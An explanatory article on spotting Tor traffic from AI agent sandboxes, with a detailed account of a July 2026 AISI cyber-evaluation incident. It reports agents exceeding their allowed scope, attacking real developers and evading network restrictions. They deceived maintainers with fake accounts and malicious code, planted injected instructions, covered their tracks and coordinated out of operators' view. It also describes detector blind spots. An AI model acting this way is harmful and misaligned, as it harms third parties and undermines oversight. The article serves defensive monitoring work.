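# Recognizing Tor and other anonymity-network traffic leaving AI agent sandboxes

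## How anonymity networks work and where a sandbox's traffic can be watched

AI agents that write and run code usually do so inside a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that keeps the code away from the rest of the network. Many sandboxes can still reach the internet, because agents need to download packages, read documentation or call web services. The organisation that runs the agent (the operator) can watch the traffic leaving the sandbox, called its egress. Most of this traffic is routine, but occasionally a log shows a connection to an address that nobody recognises. The address could belong to a package mirror, an advertising server or an entry point to Tor, a widely used anonymity network. Anonymity networks pass traffic through several servers in turn, so that no single server holds both the source and the destination.

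An operator who sees such a log entry has to work out whether the connection is Tor and, if so, whether it matters. In July 2026, an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor led staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, to discover agents acting against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. But Tor traffic can also be harmless, since many people use Tor for their work and an agent may be doing that work for them.

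### One web request through Tor

Suppose the agent's code fetches a page from example.com over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web protocol. Without Tor, the code looks up the site's IP address and connects to it. With Tor, the code first passes the connection to the Tor client, a proxy running on the same machine. It does this through SOCKS, a standard interface for proxies, so most programs that communicate over TCP (the internet's usual protocol for reliable connections) work with Tor unmodified. *Tor* (Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, 2004), the paper that set out the present design, also emphasized that Tor needs no special privileges or changes to the operating system's kernel. An agent therefore doesn't need administrator rights in its sandbox to run a Tor client.

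Next the client picks three relays, the servers that forward Tor traffic: a guard, then a middle relay, then an exit. It picks them at random, favoring relays with more bandwidth, but must follow a few rules. *Sociotechnical Aspects of Tor Relay Rejection* (Dejaeghere, Goffaux and colleagues, 2026) lists three: no relay may appear twice in a path, no two relays may have the same declared owner, and no two may be in the same block of network addresses (by default, IPv4 addresses that share their first 16 bits). Each rule makes it harder for one party to control both ends of a path.

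The client builds the path one relay at a time, following steps set out in the *Tor specifications*, which are maintained by the Tor Project, the non-profit behind the software. The client opens a TLS connection to the guard (TLS is the encryption protocol that HTTPS also uses) and negotiates a set of secret keys with it. Through the guard it reaches the middle relay and negotiates a second set, and through those two relays it reaches the exit and negotiates a third. The finished path is called a circuit. The client then sends the exit a BEGIN message with the target's name, example.com. The exit opens an ordinary TCP connection to example.com and replies with a CONNECTED message. After that, DATA messages carry the request out and the page back.

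All of this travels in cells of a fixed size, 514 bytes in current versions of the protocol, of which 509 are body. Write *m* for the contents of a cell, and *G*, *M* and *X* for encryption under the keys that the client shares with the guard, the middle relay and the exit. The client sends

$$G(M(X(m)))$$

The guard removes the outer layer and passes on *M(X(m))*. The middle relay removes the next layer and passes on *X(m)*. The exit removes the last layer, leaving *m*. On the way back, each relay adds its own layer and the client removes all three. The request in this example uses HTTPS, so *m* is itself ciphertext, and the exit has no key for it.

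Tor's developers are replacing the cipher that makes these layers. As Tor developer nickm (2025) explains in *Counter Galois Onion*, each layer of the old cipher combines the data bit by bit with a secret stream, so an attacker who flips certain bits near the start of the path will find the same bits flipped at the end. Someone who runs both a guard and an exit can use this to mark a cell and recognize it later. The new cipher turns any altered cell, and every cell after it, into garbage. In November 2025 the developers had written the code but had not yet switched it on by default in Arti, the newer of Tor's two implementations. An outside observer should see no difference, because the new format's 16-byte tag and 493 bytes of ciphertext still total 509 bytes, and TLS wraps the whole cell.

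Whoever runs the guard can see the IP address the request came from (for a sandbox, normally one of the operator's public addresses) and the address of the middle relay, but not the destination. Whoever runs the middle relay can see the addresses of the guard and the exit, but not those of the sandbox or the website. Whoever runs the exit can see that the destination is example.com, but not the sandbox's address. If the agent uses plain HTTP, they can also read the entire request, including any passwords. The website's owner sees a visit from the exit's address and can tell that it came through Tor because the list of exits is public, as the documentation of Tails (a privacy-focused operating system) points out. The owner also receives whatever the agent sends, so an agent that logs in to an account in its operator's name identifies its operator to the website, even though Tor hides its address.

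Anyone who can watch both the traffic entering the first Tor relay and the traffic leaving the last can match the two by timing and volume. Dingledine and colleagues acknowledged this weakness from the outset and listed protection against it as something Tor does not attempt, because the delays and padding required would make web browsing too slow. A sandbox operator usually sees only the traffic entering the first relay, so it can't do this matching on its own.

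### The public list and what is missing from it

A client can't choose relays without a list of them. Tor had 32 relays when the 2004 paper appeared; Dejaeghere and colleagues put the number at about 9,500 in 2026. They also count nine directory authorities, which are servers run by trusted individuals who together decide which relays are in the network. Relays regularly upload descriptions of themselves to the authorities, including their addresses and keys. Every hour, each authority produces a signed vote from the descriptions it has received. The authorities then exchange votes, compute the result and sign it. This signed result is called the consensus, and anybody can download it, including the operator of a sandbox.

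The consensus changes as volunteers start and stop running relays. Since 2019 the authorities have also left out relays running expired versions of the software, and the largest round of removals cut about a tenth of relays. Under the Tor Project's directory specification, at least three consensuses should be valid at any moment, and a client may keep using an old one for up to 24 hours after it expires. A guard that was a public relay when the client chose it may therefore appear in yesterday's log but not in this morning's consensus.

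A Tor client that starts for the first time has no consensus. It gets one from a fallback directory mirror, which the Tor Project's *Glossary* describes as one of a set of stable relays whose addresses ship with the software. On a laptop this happens once, but many sandboxes exist for a single run, so each new client has to fetch the directory again unless the operator's disk image already contains saved Tor files. An ordinary client also keeps its guards for about 120 days, according to *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network* (2026), because switching often would raise the odds of eventually choosing a malicious one. A disposable sandbox loses its choice of guards when its disk is deleted, so an operator comparing several runs will probably find a different guard in each, which isn't in itself a sign of evasion.

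The Tor Project deliberately leaves some entry relays, called bridges, out of the consensus, the public list of relays, and users get their addresses by other means. Bridges exist because governments and internet providers block the public relays, which takes little more than the list. The Tor Project acknowledges that several countries, including China and Iran, have learned to detect connections to bridges as well. The response has been pluggable transports, programs that change how the traffic between client and bridge looks. If an unfamiliar address and port in the sandbox's log match a listed relay, that is good evidence of Tor, but an address that doesn't match could still be a bridge.

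Onion services, the other special case, are servers that accept connections only through Tor and never reveal their IP addresses. Their addresses consist of a long string derived from the service's public key, followed by .onion. To make itself reachable, the service picks a few relays as introduction points and publishes a signed document that names them. A client fetches the document and checks the signature against the key in the address, which prevents anyone from passing off a forged document as the real service's, according to the Tor Project's walkthrough. The client then picks a relay as the rendezvous point, builds a circuit to it, and tells the service where to meet through an introduction point. The service builds its own circuit to the rendezvous point. The complete path has six relays, three from each side, according to *Onion-Routed Multi-Circuit Key Establishment for Quantum-Resilient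 Sessions* (2026), and the traffic never passes through an exit.

From the sandbox's side, a visit to an onion service looks much like a visit to example.com through Tor, because both appear as a TLS connection to a guard. A program inside a sandbox can also host an onion service, and all of its circuits start from the inside. A firewall that refuses incoming connections but allows outgoing ones would therefore not stop visitors from reaching the service.

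### The same request on its way out of the sandbox

A request from the sandbox starts in a process, a program that the agent has launched. It leaves the container or virtual machine through a virtual network card, crosses the host (the physical or cloud machine underneath), and then usually passes through a gateway or proxy before it reaches the internet. The operator can collect several kinds of record along the way. A DNS log lists the names, such as example.com, that programs look up to get IP addresses. The first message of a TLS handshake, which opens an encrypted connection, normally includes the server's name in readable form so that a machine hosting many sites can tell which one the visitor wants. A flow log lists addresses, ports, times and byte counts, but not content. Some operators also run an intercepting proxy, which ends the encrypted connection, reads what is inside and opens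 a new one to the real destination.

| Where the operator looks | Direct HTTPS request to example.com | The same request through Tor |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and processes in the sandbox | The command, usually with the destination in it | The same, plus a running Tor client |
| DNS log | A query for example.com | Normally no query for example.com |
| Server name in the TLS handshake | example.com | Nothing connected with example.com |
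| Flow log | The site's address, times, byte counts | The guard's address, times, byte counts |
| Intercepting proxy | The full request and the page | Most likely a failed connection |

As the DNS row shows, the destination stays out of the operator's DNS log because the client sends the name through the circuit and the exit looks it up. This depends on the software being set up properly. A program that looks up the name itself before connecting through the Tor client leaves the destination in the log, and this mistake is common enough to be worth searching for. A query for a .onion name is even more telling, since those names don't exist in the public DNS and only a program that failed to send the lookup through the Tor client would query one. A connection without a matching DNS query is only weak evidence of Tor, because some ordinary software encrypts its DNS queries and sends them to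 an outside resolver.

When an agent connects to example.com over Tor, there are two TLS handshakes. Only the one between the client and the guard is visible at the gateway, because the handshake with example.com happens later, inside Tor's layers of encryption. Tor also packs many connections into one circuit and many circuits into one TLS connection, so an agent that visits ten websites may leave a single long entry in the flow log.

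The last row is an inference from the Tor Project's specification, not a test result. A client must close its connection to a relay if the relay's identity keys differ from those it expects. An intercepting proxy presents its own certificate and can't produce the relay's keys, so the client would refuse the connection. The operator would learn that something had refused interception, but plenty of other software does that too.

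Tor helps the agent least in the first row. Dingledine and colleagues designed it to protect against an adversary who watches part of the network, interferes with traffic, and runs or takes over some of the relays, but not against one who owns the computer running the client, as a sandbox operator does. A command that fetches example.com through the local proxy contains "example.com" before anything is encrypted. A log of commands can still miss the address, because a command may start a script that assembles it from pieces or reads it from a file. An agent with administrator rights can also edit logs that stay inside the sandbox, which is a good reason to copy them out as they appear.

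The type of sandbox determines what else the operator can see. Containers share the host's kernel, so monitoring software on the host can list a container's processes and tie each connection to one of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel. From the host, the operator can see only its disk and network card, and needs a sensor inside the machine to see processes. (AISI used virtual machines to keep the agents away from its other systems.) The host is also often the last place where sandboxes have separate addresses. Beyond it, address translation commonly makes dozens of them look like one machine, so a gateway log might show that a sandbox on a given host had reached a Tor relay, but not which sandbox.

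### What Tor hides and what it leaves in view

Most detection relies on a limit that the 2004 paper lists among the things Tor's design leaves out: "Tor does not try to conceal who is connected to the network." The Tor Project's current support pages also warn that a network's administrators may be able to see a connection to Tor, though not what the user does there. *How HTTPS encryption and Tor works in Tor Browser*, another Tor Project page, lists five things an eavesdropper might see: the site, the login, the data, the user's network location, and whether Tor is in use. When the user has both Tor and HTTPS on, someone watching the local network can still see the last two. A sandbox operator already knows the location, so it learns that Tor is in use, when, and how much data is transferred. It could establish, for example, that two gigabytes left a sandbox overnight through Tor, but it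 could not tell from the network alone where they went.

This holds for ordinary Tor, in which the client connects to a public relay without disguise. Bridges and pluggable transports are designed to hide the use of Tor as well as the destination, with varying success.

Tor is also easier for the operator to spot because so few sandboxes use it. Tor protects people by mixing them into a crowd, which an advice column from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a group that trains journalists in digital security, puts at over two million users. The column cautions that an internet provider can pick out Tor users more easily where there are few of them. The operator of a cluster of agent sandboxes may see only one Tor connection in a month, while the website it reaches has many Tor visitors.

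### Ordinary reasons for Tor traffic

The connection may still be legitimate. Syverson, one of Tor's designers, writes in *Practical Vulnerabilities of the Tor Anonymity Network* that the system was originally meant to protect intelligence gathering from open sources, and he counts law enforcement officers, corporations and journalists among its users. Companies do similar work when they gather threat intelligence, which is information about what attackers are planning and selling. Their analysts may need Tor because reading a criminal forum from the company's own address identifies the company, and because some forums exist only as onion services. The Freedom of the Press Foundation adds other uses, including risky research, avoiding censorship, and SecureDrop, a system through which sources pass files to newsrooms. It notes that using Tor is legal in the United States and that the CIA has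 a site on the network.

Researchers also study the network itself. *TORCHLIGHT* (2025) is about attacks on internet-connected devices that come through Tor, and the Monero paper is about tracing cryptocurrency payments inside Tor. An operator whose agents assist with such work should expect some of them to connect, though a task's subject is only a rough guide to whether the agent will need Tor. Dejaeghere and colleagues ran their simulations on historical data. An agent repeating them would need a large download but not a Tor circuit, whereas an agent checking whether a newspaper's onion service is up would need a circuit.

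## The Tor alert at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026, security monitoring at AISI flagged data leaving one of its testing machines through Tor. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the activity of the agent on that machine, and soon found that it had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. A week later, AISI published a post about the incident and a 35-page technical report. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions (actions outside the scope the operator intended) that agents had taken on the live internet since 25 July. Accounts of the incident link only one agent's run to Tor.

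### An evaluation with open internet access

AISI was testing how well models can break into computer networks, using simulated corporate networks called cyber ranges. An agent gets a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps. This evaluation compared an existing range with a new one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 35, and five other models made the remaining 44.

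AISI gave the agents' virtual machines internet access so that the agents could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it too. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. AISI gave the agents no instruction against acting on the open internet or deceiving people. It explains that, until then, it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make them behave as their developers intend) needed one.

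In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules, but it doesn't treat this as a full explanation, because in some runs the agent exceeded that scope even though it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution.

AISI had opened internet access on purpose, so the Tor connection was not an escape from the sandbox. AISI found that no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's own systems. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* contrasts this with two cases that became known in the preceding weeks. In one, OpenAI's models escaped a sandboxed environment, and in the other, Anthropic unintentionally left internet access open.

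Willison (2026), who blogs about software and language models, was more surprised by the lack of any network restrictions than by what the agents did. AISI wrote that all its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls, which supports his reaction. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that a plan to limit agents to approved domains had been waiting since April while AISI prioritized building harder ranges.

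### From a keyword search to a Tor connection

One of Mythos 5's runs set off the alert, and the technical report's timeline of that run covers 34.5 hours. According to The Hacker News, the agent searched the open internet for anything connected to the exercise. On the code-sharing site GitHub, it found a project whose name happened to match a keyword from the range's theme. That project led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's DNS cache, a stored record of name lookups. Neither developer was connected to AISI or the test.

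The match in the cache was very weak evidence. In a follow-up on why the agent acted as it did, AISI researchers point out that the cache held lookups of common services, which imply nothing about this particular developer (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

The agent chose a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the intended victim will later install. It planned to hide malicious code in one developer's project, wait for an automatic update to carry the code onto a machine inside the range, and then take control of the machine. It researched both maintainers (the people who run a project and decide which changes to accept), confirmed that one of their email addresses was live, and checked when its target was usually online.

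The agent needed a GitHub account to submit code, and more accounts to invent supporters. AISI reports that the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. The agent presumably chose Tor so that GitHub would see an exit relay's address instead of AISI's.

Press accounts differ on whether Tor helped the agent create fake accounts. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent created several by using Tor to bypass the sign-up checks. The Hacker News reports that the sign-ups over Tor failed at GitHub's CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots, and that the agent then switched to a different proxy, where no puzzle appeared. The second account is more specific, and it is plausible because GitHub can recognize sign-ups from Tor's public exits and scrutinize them more. If it is right, Tor contributed nothing to the attack,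 and the agent got its accounts through a proxy that a Tor alert would not have caught.

After getting an account, the agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or refuse. The change fixed a real bug but also hid a program that would have installed malware, exposing the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded its installers. The agent went through three versions of the malicious part, replacing each one after people on the thread spotted it. It posted from a second account that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, then used the first account to thank the second. It also contacted both maintainers under invented names. Two of the five file transfers it sent them carried malicious code, and the other three were attempts to persuade the recipient to accept the change.

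The agent also hid instructions in a bug report on GitHub, where AI coding assistants might read and follow them. A suspicious user ran the script in an isolated container to see what it did, and the agent briefly had full control of that container. It set up a program there to look for GitHub credentials but never retrieved anything. The same user publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied the accusation, rewrote the history of its change to remove the evidence, and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer closed the pull request. GitHub's standard hold on first-time contributors had also kept the project's automated checks from running on the code.

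AISI acknowledges that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance. The people who refused the code were outside AISI, and there is no indication in the published accounts that they knew an AI agent or a government test was involved.

### The alert and the hour that followed

AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, so at least 33 of the 34.5 hours in this run's timeline must have passed before the alert, and the run must have begun by the early hours of 27 July. Other agents had started to act outside the range on Saturday 25 July.

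AISI's post gives a time of day for the alert but not for the Tor connection that caused it. The pull request already existed when staff looked, minutes after the alert. The agent may have turned to Tor only after opening the pull request, when it needed another account. This is consistent with The Hacker News's description of the sign-up attempts as part of the pressure campaign around the pull request. Alternatively, or in addition, the alert may have come long after the connection, which is consistent with AISI's remark that its security team detected the traffic "after the fact".

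The alert came from general monitoring. AISI thinks that monitoring built specifically for this evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

When the alert fired, staff knew little more than that one testing machine was sending data out through Tor. That could have been a serious leak or a harmless download, since any use of Tor sends some data out. AISI doesn't say how much data left or what it contained, but the agent's efforts to get around GitHub's restrictions, which AISI gives as the explanation for the alert, would not have required much. The data can hardly have included the model itself, because its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were not on the machine. AISI used Mythos 5 through the developer's API, an interface to a model running on someone else's computers.

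Staff quickly found the pull request in the agent's transcript, the record of its commands, messages and reasoning. They then declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations. They terminated the runs, isolated the machines involved, and disabled internal access to the most capable models. NeuralTrust, a security company, says access was disabled in the afternoon, across the whole organisation.

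AISI puts containment within one hour of the alert in one part of its post and roughly one hour after discovery in another. The difference is small, since the review began within minutes. OpenAI and iTnews also give about an hour, but their figures probably come from AISI, so they aren't independent confirmation.

AISI reacted quickly to the alert, in an hour, but this was around three days after the first unsanctioned action. Stopping the machines did not remove what the agents had already left on GitHub, so AISI later worked with GitHub to remove that material and notify the users the agents had contacted.

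### What the transcript review added

The first look at the transcript uncovered one attack. Over the following days, AISI used automated scans and expert reading to review all 122 runs, which The Record says contained more than 212,000 messages. The review found more incidents, bringing the total to 19 recorded actions across 10 runs. Most of the actions outside the first run did not involve Tor and, as far as the published accounts show, triggered no alert.

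| Activity | Which runs | Outside services | Reported use of Tor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pull request, fake supporters, messages to maintainers | One Mythos 5 run | GitHub, email, a file-transfer service | Attempts to register GitHub accounts |
| 145 code repositories seeded with a malicious installer, and a leaked access token | Another Mythos 5 run | GitHub | None |
| Use of the leaked token | Three further runs, one of them by GPT-5.6 Sol | GitHub | None |
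| Attack tools made reachable from the internet | Four Mythos 5 runs and one GPT-5.6 Sol run | Tunnelling services | None |

In the second of these, a Mythos 5 agent used GitHub to control its attack. It put the same installer in 145 repositories and publicly posted an access token, which works like a password. At least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updating service, ran code from those repositories. AISI found no sign that the code escaped the containers, and GitHub expects code to run there.

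Agents in three other runs found the token and used it. The original agent could have replaced the token, but it left a note with rules for sharing the account. According to The Record, the note advised the other agents on how to avoid exhausting the account's usage limits and asked them to share any solutions they found. AISI had isolated the runs from one another in its own environment, but every agent could read and write on GitHub, so they communicated there. In a network log, this would have looked like several machines connecting to GitHub, a site that programmers use all day.

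GPT-5.6 Sol's run relied on tunnelling services, which give a program on a private machine a public address. Visitors reach the program over a connection opened from the inside, as with an onion service. iTnews reports that the model opened accounts with six providers of tunnelling and domain-name services and got past four CAPTCHAs to do so. It then put a malicious DNS server on the internet to attack the range's target machine. The attack failed because the server used a non-standard port that no ordinary resolver would query. OpenAI found no evidence that a real resolver had contacted the server.

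If the agent in the first run had tried the other proxy before Tor, the 28 July alert might never have happened. The pull request would still have failed, because its refusal didn't depend on AISI. But AISI might not have learned about the pull request for some time, and until then it would have had no particular reason to reread the other runs. AISI also decided to audit its past evaluations, which shows that it could not rule out earlier cases that had triggered no alert.

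The 19 actions came from ten runs, the worst of which AISI found through a Tor alert. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, so Mythos 5's 17 came from the other nine. That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21 percent) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (about 3 percent). AISI does not offer the figures as a comparison of the models, and The Hacker News notes that the technical report doesn't establish that the two were tested under matching conditions. The runs also influenced one another, since GPT-5.6 Sol's agent was among those that picked up the leaked token. The number of actions depends on how AISI divided up long chains of behaviour, and most of the 19 belong to a few connected sequences, driven largely by the agent that had tried Tor.

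The pull request and the Tor connection are not in doubt, but the transcripts are weaker evidence of why the agents acted as they did, including why one chose Tor at a given moment. In August, AISI had only a smaller Anthropic model's summary of Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record reports that the smaller model at one point appeared to refuse to continue because the plans involved deception and compromised accounts. Järviniemi and colleagues later worked with the full reasoning of the models in their own experiments, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for a separate review.

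### How the monitoring may have recognized Tor

AISI does not explain in its post how it identified the traffic as Tor, and the press accounts of the technical report don't name a method either. The post describes the signal once as "unusual data transfers" and elsewhere as data leaving through Tor. The monitoring might have flagged an unusual transfer that an analyst later identified as Tor. It might equally have matched the destination against the public list of relays, or detected the way a Tor client opens its connection.

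The Tor traffic behind the 28 July alert was most likely undisguised, and so probably easy to recognize. The agent's obstacle was GitHub, which saw only the far end of the circuit. An agent that only needs to get past GitHub has no reason to use a bridge or disguise its connection to the first relay. No account mentions either of these, or any other attempt to hide from AISI's monitoring.

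## Matching destinations against lists of Tor relays

If AISI's monitoring identified Tor by its destination, it used a method available to anyone with a flow log and an internet connection. The detector checks whether the Tor consensus in force at the time of each outbound connection lists a relay at the destination address and port. It needs no software inside the sandbox and decrypts nothing. Most of its errors come from using the wrong list or an old one.

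### What the consensus records about a relay

The consensus is a text file with a short entry for each relay. According to the Tor Project's *Vote and consensus status document formats*, an entry gives the relay's nickname, a hash of its identity key, its IPv4 address and the port where it accepts Tor connections. It may also include one IPv6 address and port. Each entry lists flags, which are labels that the directory authorities vote on. The Guard flag marks a relay suitable as the first in a path, and the Exit flag marks one that passes traffic on to commonly used internet ports. The entry still has a field for when the relay last published its description, but the authorities may now fill it with a fixed value, so it's useless for working out a relay's age.

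The Tor Project's *Consensus Health* page shows 9,414 running relays in the consensus of midnight UTC on 16 November 2026. About 2,800 had the Exit flag and roughly 3,300 had the Guard flag, with some relays having both. A little over half (5,215) had an IPv6 address. Tor's directory authorities accept up to eight relays on one IP address, each on its own port, so a detector should match the address and port together.

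It should also match against more than one consensus. With a new one every hour and at least three valid at once, each lasts about three hours, plus the 24 for which a client may still use an expired one. Write *VA* for the time a consensus *C* becomes valid and *VU* for the time it expires. A client that connects at time *t* may then be using any consensus for which

$$VA(C) \le t < VU(C) + 24\text{ hours}$$

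That comes to about 27 consensuses, and the detector should report a match if the address and port appear in any of them. A client can also get a new consensus slightly early. The Tor Project's *Outline* of its directory system describes a short period, usually five minutes, before each consensus takes effect, when the authorities have already computed it and are exchanging signatures. For a connection in the last few minutes of an hour, the detector should also check the next consensus.

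### Where the lists come from

The Tor Project's CollecTor service archives the hourly consensuses, with those from the last 72 hours available as plain text and older ones as compressed bundles. An operator that responds to an alert within a day or so can therefore download the whole 27-hour window without unpacking anything.

The archive is not always complete. Fenske (2026) pointed out in *April and May Microdescriptor Consensuses?* that two months of one version of the consensus were missing. Silvia Puglisi of the Tor Project confirmed that the archive had failed to store them, and that other data from April and probably May was also missing. The project still had the data in a database and offered to share it, but an operator that may need to investigate old runs should save its own copy of each consensus, which takes few resources.

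Onionoo, a web service for looking up relays, is quicker for a single address. By default it covers relays that have run in the past week. The Tor Project lists what it returns for each relay:

- the addresses and ports where the relay accepts Tor connections
- any IPv4 addresses it has used to exit to the internet in the past 24 hours
- when it first and last appeared in a consensus
- when it last stopped using an address or port

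Onionoo's search can mislead an analyst because it matches the beginning of an address as text, so a search for 203.0.113.4 will also return a relay at 203.0.113.40. The search also covers the addresses relays use for exiting, where there may be no relay accepting connections.

ExoneraTor is better suited to old logs. According to the Tor Project's *Metrics* page, it takes an IP address and a date and reports whether the address was in use as a Tor relay. Because a date is less precise than the timestamp in a flow log, the operator still needs the consensuses for borderline cases.

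The Tor Project also publishes lists of exit addresses, including a bulk exit list that websites can load into a firewall. These lists include addresses that the consensus lacks, because a Tor Project service called TorDNSEL sends test traffic through the exits and records the addresses where it comes out. In a 2010 example in the CollecTor documentation, one relay accepted Tor connections at one address but sent traffic out from both that address and a second one. A website that checked visitors against the consensus alone would have missed those arriving from the second address.

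### Guards for outbound traffic, exits for inbound

A sandbox connects to a guard, while the website receives a connection from an exit. The sandbox operator therefore needs the addresses where relays accept connections, and the website owner needs the exit list. People often confuse the two, partly because ready-made "Tor lists" are often exit lists. In the July incident, GitHub could use an exit list, whereas AISI would have needed a list of guards.

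An exit list catches some outbound connections, because some guards are also exits. nothingtohide.nl's *Tor Network Health Dashboard*, a statistics site for relay operators, counted 5,273 guards around 1 December 2026, of which 1,465 (28 percent) were also exits. Another copy of the *Tor Network Health Dashboard* put the share at 17 percent on 5 November. Both dashboards count far more guards than the Consensus Health page, so these percentages are rough. They probably also overstate how many connections an exit list would catch, because Tor clients tend to save relays with exit capacity for the end of the path. Even at the higher figure, a sandbox operator using only an exit list would miss more than 70 percent of guards.

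This kind of mistake is hard to notice because the exit list loads without errors and even produces an occasional alert while most Tor connections go undetected. Operators can easily check for it by testing whether the detector recognizes a few relays from the current consensus that have the Guard flag but not the Exit flag.

Cloud security products have separate alerts for the two directions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) added two alerts for outbound Tor traffic to GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, in November 2018 (*Amazon GuardDuty Adds Three New Threat Detections*, 2018). According to AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types*, the TorClient alert means that a virtual machine has connected to a guard or a directory authority, and the TorRelay alert means that a machine appears to be acting as a relay. Both alerts use flow logs and have high severity by default.

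AWS doesn't explain how GuardDuty distinguishes a client from a relay, but the number of different relays a machine contacts would be a natural clue. Under the current consensus settings, clients spread their circuits over two main guards, while a relay exchanges traffic with a large part of the network. An operator could apply the same test to its own flow logs. A sandbox that has connected to two or three listed relays looks like a client, and one that has connected to hundreds looks like a relay or a program scanning the network.

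GuardDuty has two limitations that matter for agent sandboxes. Its alerts based on flow logs don't support IPv6, and more than half of relays have an IPv6 address, so operators that rely on these alerts have a reason to turn off IPv6 in their sandboxes. AWS also warns that an alert may lack details about a machine that has already shut down, so operators of short-lived sandboxes should keep their own record of which run used which machine.

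For inbound traffic, GuardDuty has a TorIPCaller alert, which AWS's *Why did I receive a GuardDuty finding type UnauthorizedAccess* says means that someone has used an account's credentials from the address of a Tor exit. *Suspicious AI model usage from a Tor exit node*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar alert for when a cloud identity (a user or program with an account) calls an AI model from a Tor exit. The alert uses the audit logs of AWS or Google Cloud. Its severity is high if the call succeeds and informational if it fails.

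This alert covers calls arriving at a model, so it may be less useful to the operator of an AI agent than its name suggests. The obvious case is someone using stolen credentials while hiding their location. An agent that used Tor to reach GitHub would not trigger the alert unless it also called a model through Tor, using an account whose audit logs the product monitors.

### Looking up one flow record

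Suppose an operator finds the following record in its flow log. The destination address is reserved for documentation, and the figures are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Start | 16 November 2026, 14:20:05 UTC |
| Source | 10.0.4.17 (a sandbox) |
| Destination | 203.0.113.40, port 9001 |
| Protocol | TCP |
| Data sent and received | 1.9 MB out, 6.2 MB in |

The operator first checks the protocol, because an undisguised Tor client connects to relays only over TCP. It then collects the 27 consensuses that a client might have been using at 14:20, from the one that took effect at 12:00 on 15 November to the one that took effect at 14:00 on 16 November. It searches each for a relay at 203.0.113.40 on port 9001. Suppose it finds one in every consensus, each time with the Guard flag.

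The operator can then be fairly confident that this was a Tor connection. Another program, such as a network scanner, could have connected to the same port, but it probably would not have exchanged eight megabytes with the relay. The search should use the connection's start time, because a Tor connection can stay open for hours and the relay may drop off the list in that time.

Confidence in a match depends on matching the exact address. According to nothingtohide.nl's dashboard, ten network operators account for 61 percent of Tor's consensus weight, which clients use to choose relays. Two large hosting companies, OVH and Hetzner, are among the top three. They also host many ordinary websites, so a rule that flagged neighboring addresses, or everything at the same company, would soon flag harmless downloads.

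A month-old list of relay addresses without ports is a cruder detector, and it gives the wrong answer if the record is changed slightly.

| Change to the record | Month-old list of addresses | Address, port and protocol against 27 consensuses |
|---|---|---|
| None: the guard has been at this address for a year | Match | Match |
| The guard moved to this address two weeks ago | No match | Match |
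| The guard left two weeks ago, and a package mirror now has the address | False match | No match |
| The connection goes to a website on port 443 of the guard's address | False match | No match |
| The packets are time queries to UDP port 123 of the guard's address | False match | No match |
| The relay joined the network an hour ago | No match | Match, without the Guard flag |
| The address belongs to a bridge | No match | No match |

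#### A stale list

A list of Tor relays becomes noticeably incomplete within a month. In early December, 13.8 percent of the relays on nothingtohide.nl's dashboard were less than a month old, and 39.1 percent were less than six months old. An old list also lacks the current addresses of older relays that have since moved.

A list that misses 13.8 percent of relays can miss a smaller share of Tor connections, however, because an ordinary client won't choose a new relay as its guard. All of the directory authorities' published thresholds require the authority to have known a relay for at least eight days before it gets the Guard flag, and most also require a record of at least 98 percent uptime. A week-old list of all relays should therefore still contain nearly every guard that such a client could choose, except those that have changed address or were offline when the operator downloaded the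 list. A list of only Guard-flagged relays will go out of date faster, because relays that were too new for the flag last week may have it today.

Old lists also produce false alarms when an address passes to someone else. The *NTP* page in the documentation for Security Onion, a free network-monitoring platform, describes one cause. Computers use the NTP protocol to set their clocks, and volunteers run many NTP servers through a project called the NTP Pool. Some volunteers have home connections whose addresses change, so a time server can end up with an address that once belonged to a Tor relay. The page warns that this leads to Tor alerts for traffic on port 123, the NTP port.

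#### A shared address

An up-to-date list can also cause false alarms. In *Tor exit node added to the pool?*, a thread on the NTP Pool's forum, a user reported that monitoring tools had detected connections to a Tor exit. The traffic was NTP, and the server was a legitimate pool member that shared its address with the exit. Another participant recommended having the alerts ignore time queries to Tor relays. Lists of non-exit relays cause the same problem. An alert from January 2018, posted in the Netgate forum thread *PROTOCOL-DNS DNS query amplification attempt*, reads "Known Tor Relay/Router (Not Exit) Node UDP Traffic", but the packet came from port 123, the NTP port.

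Agent sandboxes are especially prone to this false alarm. A new virtual machine often sets its clock when it starts, so an operator that creates thousands of machines sends thousands of time queries to servers chosen from the pool. An alert could appear before the agent runs any commands. Security Onion suggests choosing a preferred time provider instead of the pool. Having the Tor detector check for TCP also prevents the false alarm, without changing the clock settings.

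Matching the port as well as the address avoids flagging websites that share an address with a relay but use a different port. The port alone doesn't distinguish Tor traffic, because relays can use the same ports as ordinary services. The relay in *View Relay "2mpe"*, for example, accepts Tor connections on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS. A rule that matched only port 9001, which relays have traditionally used, would miss it.

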